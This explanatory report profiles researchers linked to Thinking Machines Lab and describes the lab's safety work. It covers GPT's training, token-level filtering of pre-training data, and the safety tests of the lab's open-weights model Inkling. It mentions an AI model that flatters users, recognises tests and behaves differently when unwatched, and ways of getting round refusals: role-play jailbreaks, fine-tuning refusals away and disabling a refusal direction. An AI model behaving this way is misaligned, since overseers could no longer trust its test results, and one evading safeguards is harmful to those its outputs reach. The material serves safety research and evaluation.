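The following year's paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, tested a version of that idea. At the time, researchers usually designed a separate network for each task, such as answering exam questions or comparing two sentences, and trained it on labeled examples, which were expensive. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues used one network for every task and trained it in two steps. Their network was the first GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer.

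In the first step, the model learned to predict text from more than 7,000 unpublished books. The program adjusted the parameters Θ to raise

*L*₁ = Σᵢ log *P*(*u*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ₋ₖ, …, *u*ᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where *u*ᵢ is a token and *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Raising this sum is the same as lowering the −log *p* penalty of pre-training. Radford and colleagues chose books because they contain long stretches of continuous text. A rival collection of similar size had its sentences in shuffled order, so a model could not learn from it how a paragraph develops. After 100 passes through the books, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 18 equally likely tokens.

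The second step was fine-tuning on labeled examples. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₘ with the correct label *y*, the program raised

*L*₃ = Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ) + λ · *L*₁

The first term rewards correct answers. The second, with a weight λ of 0.5, keeps training the model to predict the text of the examples, which helped it learn faster and do better on new cases. Three passes through the labeled data were usually enough.

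They needed almost no new parameters for each task because they rewrote every task as a single string of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they joined the passage and question with each possible answer, had the model score each resulting string, and picked the answer with the highest score.

The model set records on 9 of 12 tasks, often beating networks built for a single task. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, it scored 86.5%, up from 77.6%. On English exams for Chinese school students, it scored 59.0%, up from 53.3%. Pre-training reduced the need for labeled examples but did not remove it. The model's clearest failure was on a task with only about 2,500 of them, where it scored 56%, below an older system's 61.7%.

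Radford and colleagues credit the two-step recipe to earlier researchers, who had pre-trained language models and fine-tuned them to classify text. But those researchers used recurrent networks, which had trouble connecting words far apart, and tested them on fewer kinds of task. The transformer, then a year-old design from Google, handled long passages better. Radford was also the first author of the paper on GPT-2 (2019), a model more than ten times as large that could attempt many tasks without fine-tuning.

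His later work applied similar methods to pictures and sound. CLIP (2021) was trained on 400 million captioned pictures to score how well a text fits a picture, so it can sort pictures into categories without labeled examples of them. In an experiment, Kirillov's group at Meta used it to let SAM accept a phrase such as "a wheel" in place of a click. Whisper (2022) was trained to transcribe speech on 680,000 hours of recordings. OpenAI's staff explained in *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, a question session for developers, that they still used Whisper to transcribe users' speech, though GPT-4o generated its replies directly from the audio.

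Radford left OpenAI in December 2024 to do independent research, which has since included work on filtering training data. Gülen (2025) reported that Radford received a subpoena in February 2025 in a copyright case against OpenAI. A subpoena demands evidence and does not imply that he was accused of wrongdoing. He was an obvious person to ask about how OpenAI built its early models because he was the lead author of the first GPT paper.

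### The advisory roles

Thinking Machines Lab added McGrew and Radford to its website as advisors in March 2025 with little publicity, and reporters noticed in early April. Anochie (2025), in *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Gains Momentum with High-Profile Advisers from OpenAI*, took the additions as a sign of the lab's growing influence. They show at least that two of OpenAI's best-known researchers were willing to be publicly associated with the lab. A lab spokesperson had not answered questions about the appointments when All Global News published its report.

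There is no public information about the advisors' duties, pay or influence on the lab's decisions. Startups often pay advisors in shares, but it is not known whether Thinking Machines Lab did.

It is also unclear whether McGrew or Radford still advises the lab. Archived text of the lab's home page from July 2025 and July 2026 includes no names of staff or advisors, so the absence of these two is no sign that they left. McGrew has since had his own company to build, which may leave him less time to advise the lab.

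## What they have said and published about AI safety

A person's own statements are the best evidence of what they think about AI safety. Their research is weaker evidence, because people take up problems for many reasons. A company's statement is weaker still, because an employee may disagree with it or have had no part in writing it.

### Personal statements and open letters

Radford has stated the clearest position of the seven. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford wrote that safeguards added in post-training are currently neither robust nor effective enough, so filtering a model's pre-training data is safer. They also wrote that developers should not rely on filtering alone. Radford signed as an independent researcher, so the paper is not a statement of Thinking Machines Lab's position.

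In a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, McGrew talked mainly about what AI will be able to do. He predicted that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would become so plentiful that their price would fall to the cost of the computing, with large effects on law and medicine. This economic forecast doesn't show how he rates the risk of misuse or of losing control of AI.

Zoph and McGrew posted farewell messages when they left OpenAI in September 2024. Zoph described leaving as a personal decision about his career and was optimistic about the company, and McGrew wrote that it was time for a break. Neither raised a safety concern, unlike Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment work and criticized the company's priorities when he left that May. They may have had concerns they didn't mention, since departing executives have many reasons to stay on good terms with a former employer.

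Metz, Schoenholz, Kirillov and Lachman are not known for public statements about AI safety.

Open letters add little evidence of the seven's views on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, called for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Its leading signatories include Murati and Schulman but none of the seven, though the full list is much longer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures on that call, and it is unclear whether any of the seven signed.

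In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 had signed the statement when Fortune (2026) reported on it. An early copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 names, and none of the seven is among them. Another 267 had signed anonymously, and more people signed later. Radford was working independently, McGrew had his own company and Zoph was between jobs, so these three were probably not eligible to sign. Rathi signed, as did Schulman, who commented that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

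### Earlier research related to safety

Three of the seven worked at Google on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, such as a photograph with changes too small to see. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Zoph, Schoenholz and two colleagues found that errors rose with the size of the alteration in much the same way across many networks. They also used Zoph's automated search to find a network design that resisted attacks better than earlier ones.

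Metz and Schoenholz then worked with Justin Gilmer and others on *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained a network to tell which of two 500-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, a point belonged to. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but the researchers still found points it got wrong by deliberately searching for them.

The researchers traced this to geometry. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of a sphere of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

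2.3 / √*d*

With 500 dimensions, that distance is about 0.1, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. A network can therefore have a low error rate and still have an error close to almost every input. Real pictures and text do not lie on spheres, so the result is a warning about random testing and doesn't measure how fragile any actual product is.

Radford helped develop the method of training models from human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. He co-wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes how OpenAI researchers applied an early version of the method to GPT-2. He also co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on the release of GPT-2. The company released the model in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse.

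Kirillov's work on GPT-4o's voice included training the model to refuse some requests, but the published results are OpenAI's. McGrew's own research was in robotics, and Lachman worked in operations.

### Filtering training data token by token

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. The model still has the knowledge, however, and users can often reach it with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford instead tried to stop the model from learning the material.

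Earlier researchers had mostly removed whole documents, which throws away a lot of harmless text to catch a few bad passages. A looser filter lets those passages through. Radford had already seen how much a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2 was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the occasional quotation.

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The aim was a model that was bad at medicine and still good at everything else, including biology. They filtered the data in four steps:

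1. They ran sample texts through Gemma 2, an open-weights model from Google, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into about 16,000 features. Other AI models described the features and picked out those related to medicine, which left 600 after weak descriptions were dropped.
2. They labeled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of them, so that all of "insert the catheter" counted and not just the last word.
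3. Labeling the whole training set this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small, cheap classifier on the labels. It reads text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing.
4. During pre-training, the program left the flagged tokens out of the penalty.

With *m*ₜ equal to 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, and *p*ₜ the probability the model gave to the correct token, the penalty becomes

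−Σₜ (1 − *m*ₜ) · log *p*ₜ

Training did not reward the model for predicting medical words, so it did not push the model to learn how. In the milder version of the method, the model could still use the flagged tokens as context, while in the stricter version, called removal, Rathi and Radford also replaced them with a placeholder.

They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by how much computing a model trained on unfiltered data would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, removal had the same effect as cutting the computing about 7,000-fold. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting it about 30-fold. Both methods worked better on larger models.

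The 7,000 figure compares how well two models learned medical text during pre-training. It doesn't mean that an attacker would have to work 7,000 times as hard. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they caught up with an unfiltered one. Removal took about 13 times as much text to undo as RMU, a leading method for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. That is a substantial advantage, but someone with the model's parameters, enough medical text and enough computing power can still restore the knowledge.

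The filtered models also did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When graded by another AI model, their written answers were about a tenth as correct as the ordinary model's, and one answer included the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria." Scores in science and other subjects hardly changed, apart from a small drop in biology.

After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates. Rathi and Radford's explanation for the first result is that the model only has to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. Relying on unfamiliarity also limits the method, because the filtered models were worse at telling neurology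 from infectious disease, and a developer therefore could not easily set different rules for the two.

The main doubt is whether the results apply to real dangers in much larger models. Inkling has over 500 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a very capable model might learn from the few passages the filter misses, or look up what it lacks with a search tool. Even small increases in labeling errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for poor labels, but it also removes more useful text. Because much dangerous knowledge is also useful, they suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one.

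### The lab's commitments and its July 2026 essay

Thinking Machines Lab set out an "empirical and iterative approach to AI safety" when it launched in February 2025, combining research with careful testing in the real world. It committed to preventing misuse of its models while giving users as much freedom as possible, sharing methods for building safe systems with the industry, and supporting outside research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) by releasing code, data and model specifications. Five of the seven were at the lab by then, and McGrew and Radford became advisors later.

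Thinking Machines published its fullest account of its aims in July 2026, six months after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz left. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* defines the lab's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment."

The argument starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning. Much useful knowledge is local, changes constantly and is hard to write down, so a planner can't collect it, however intelligent the planner is. The lab believes the same is true of values. If a few companies decide how every AI system behaves, anyone who gains control of those companies gains a great deal of power. The lab also warns that governments and companies may stop caring about people whose work they no longer need, citing *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, both of whom worked at the lab by July 2026.

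The lab proposes "decentralized alignment," in which many organizations train their own values into their own models. It considers prompts too shallow for this because they change how a model sounds but not its deeper behavior. If prompts could change a central model's core behavior, that model would also be easy to attack.

This is a good argument for letting a hospital and a law firm have different assistants, but a weaker one for letting every owner decide whether a model will help with a cyberattack, because the victims have no say in how someone else's model behaves. The lab partly concedes this, acknowledging that anyone who can change a model deeply can also make it harmful. It promises research on making models safer without taking ownership away from users, but the essay doesn't give a method.

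### Inkling's safety tests

Along with Inkling, the lab published test results in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). One of the tests, FORTRESS, pairs requests designed to get dangerous help out of a model with similar but harmless ones. A model does well by resisting the first kind and answering the second. StrongREJECT is a set of requests that a model should refuse. Higher is better in every column:

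| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

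The models score about the same on StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS, Inkling resisted attacks slightly better than any other open-weights model in the comparison and still answered nearly all the harmless requests. That fits the lab's aim of preventing misuse without restricting users much. Claude Fable 5 resisted attacks far better than Inkling but failed on almost half of the harmless requests. GPT 5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both measures, so Inkling could have improved on one without getting worse on the other.

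Inkling still failed on 22% of the adversarial requests. The lab reported that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when they are framed as role-play or asked indirectly, and advised developers to add their own filters.

Refusals matter less for a model that anyone can download, because users can train them away. Thinking Machines therefore also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested what they could do. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the lab published on July 31, reports that these versions gave no more help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than existing open-weights models did.

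Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage. According to the lab, none found that Inkling would add meaningfully to the risks from models already available.

The lab had promised to share its safety practices, but it gave no scores for the weapons, cyberattack or sabotage tests, so outsiders have to take its conclusion largely on trust. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model card was "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs."

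Another weakness of comparing a model only with those already available is that small increases in danger can add up as each developer releases something about as dangerous as the last release. The lab called such a comparison "important but not sufficient" and said it had also considered whether Inkling's ease of use and customization would make harmful abilities easier to reach.

### Learning safety through deployment

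At its launch, the lab wrote that current methods such as red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures) and monitoring after release "provide valuable insights that will extend to future, more capable systems." The claim is modest, since insights can carry over even if the methods stop working.

There is a good case for learning from real use, because millions of people will try things that no tester thought of. In April 2025, after all seven had left OpenAI for the first time, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but users noticed the problem within days and the company withdrew the update.

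Open weights also let outside researchers study how a model works. Thinking Machines points out that such studies showed how shallow refusals are. Researchers found they could switch refusals off by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that much of the training affected only the first few words of an answer.

But OpenAI's correction worked because the failure was visible, did limited harm and affected a model that the company still controlled. A more capable model's failure might not be visible, because the model could recognize a test, behave well and act differently afterward. When Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*, he wrote in a comment that akrolsmir copied, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

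The lab had Apollo Research check whether Inkling could tell when it was being tested, and concluded from its evaluations that the model was well below the leading ones in the abilities that would make loss of control a concern. This is reasonable evidence about Inkling but little help in judging a stronger successor, because the reassurance comes largely from what Inkling cannot do. Red-teaming will probably remain useful, since a deliberate search finds errors that random tests miss, as in *Adversarial Spheres*, though that experiment did not involve a network that hides its errors.

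Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text about how researchers test and monitor AI out of training data as one possible response, so that a model knows less about how to evade them. They expect their results to extend to this but have not tried it.

Open weights also remove OpenAI's remedy. Thinking Machines can monitor customers on Tinker and cut them off, but it cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies of Inkling. Monitoring was one of the lab's own two examples of a method that would carry over. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that summer that AI models could be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, though Willison also quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

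Thinking Machines accepts that releasing a model's weights is irreversible and that refusals are not a lasting safeguard. It proposes opening a model first to a small group, then to the public under monitoring, and releasing the weights only if the evidence supports it. This would give security specialists time to repair weak points, and the lab could stop at any stage. The lab also sees promise in keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but considers the approach unproven. It cites earlier studies of filtering whole documents, not Radford's paper.

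Inkling skipped most of these stages. Outside testers had early access, but the lab released the model on Tinker and its downloadable weights to the public on the same day. The lab argues that Inkling was not powerful enough to need more caution, and expects its approach to change as its models near the frontier. It has not settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what would make it stop, and has promised a more detailed framework.
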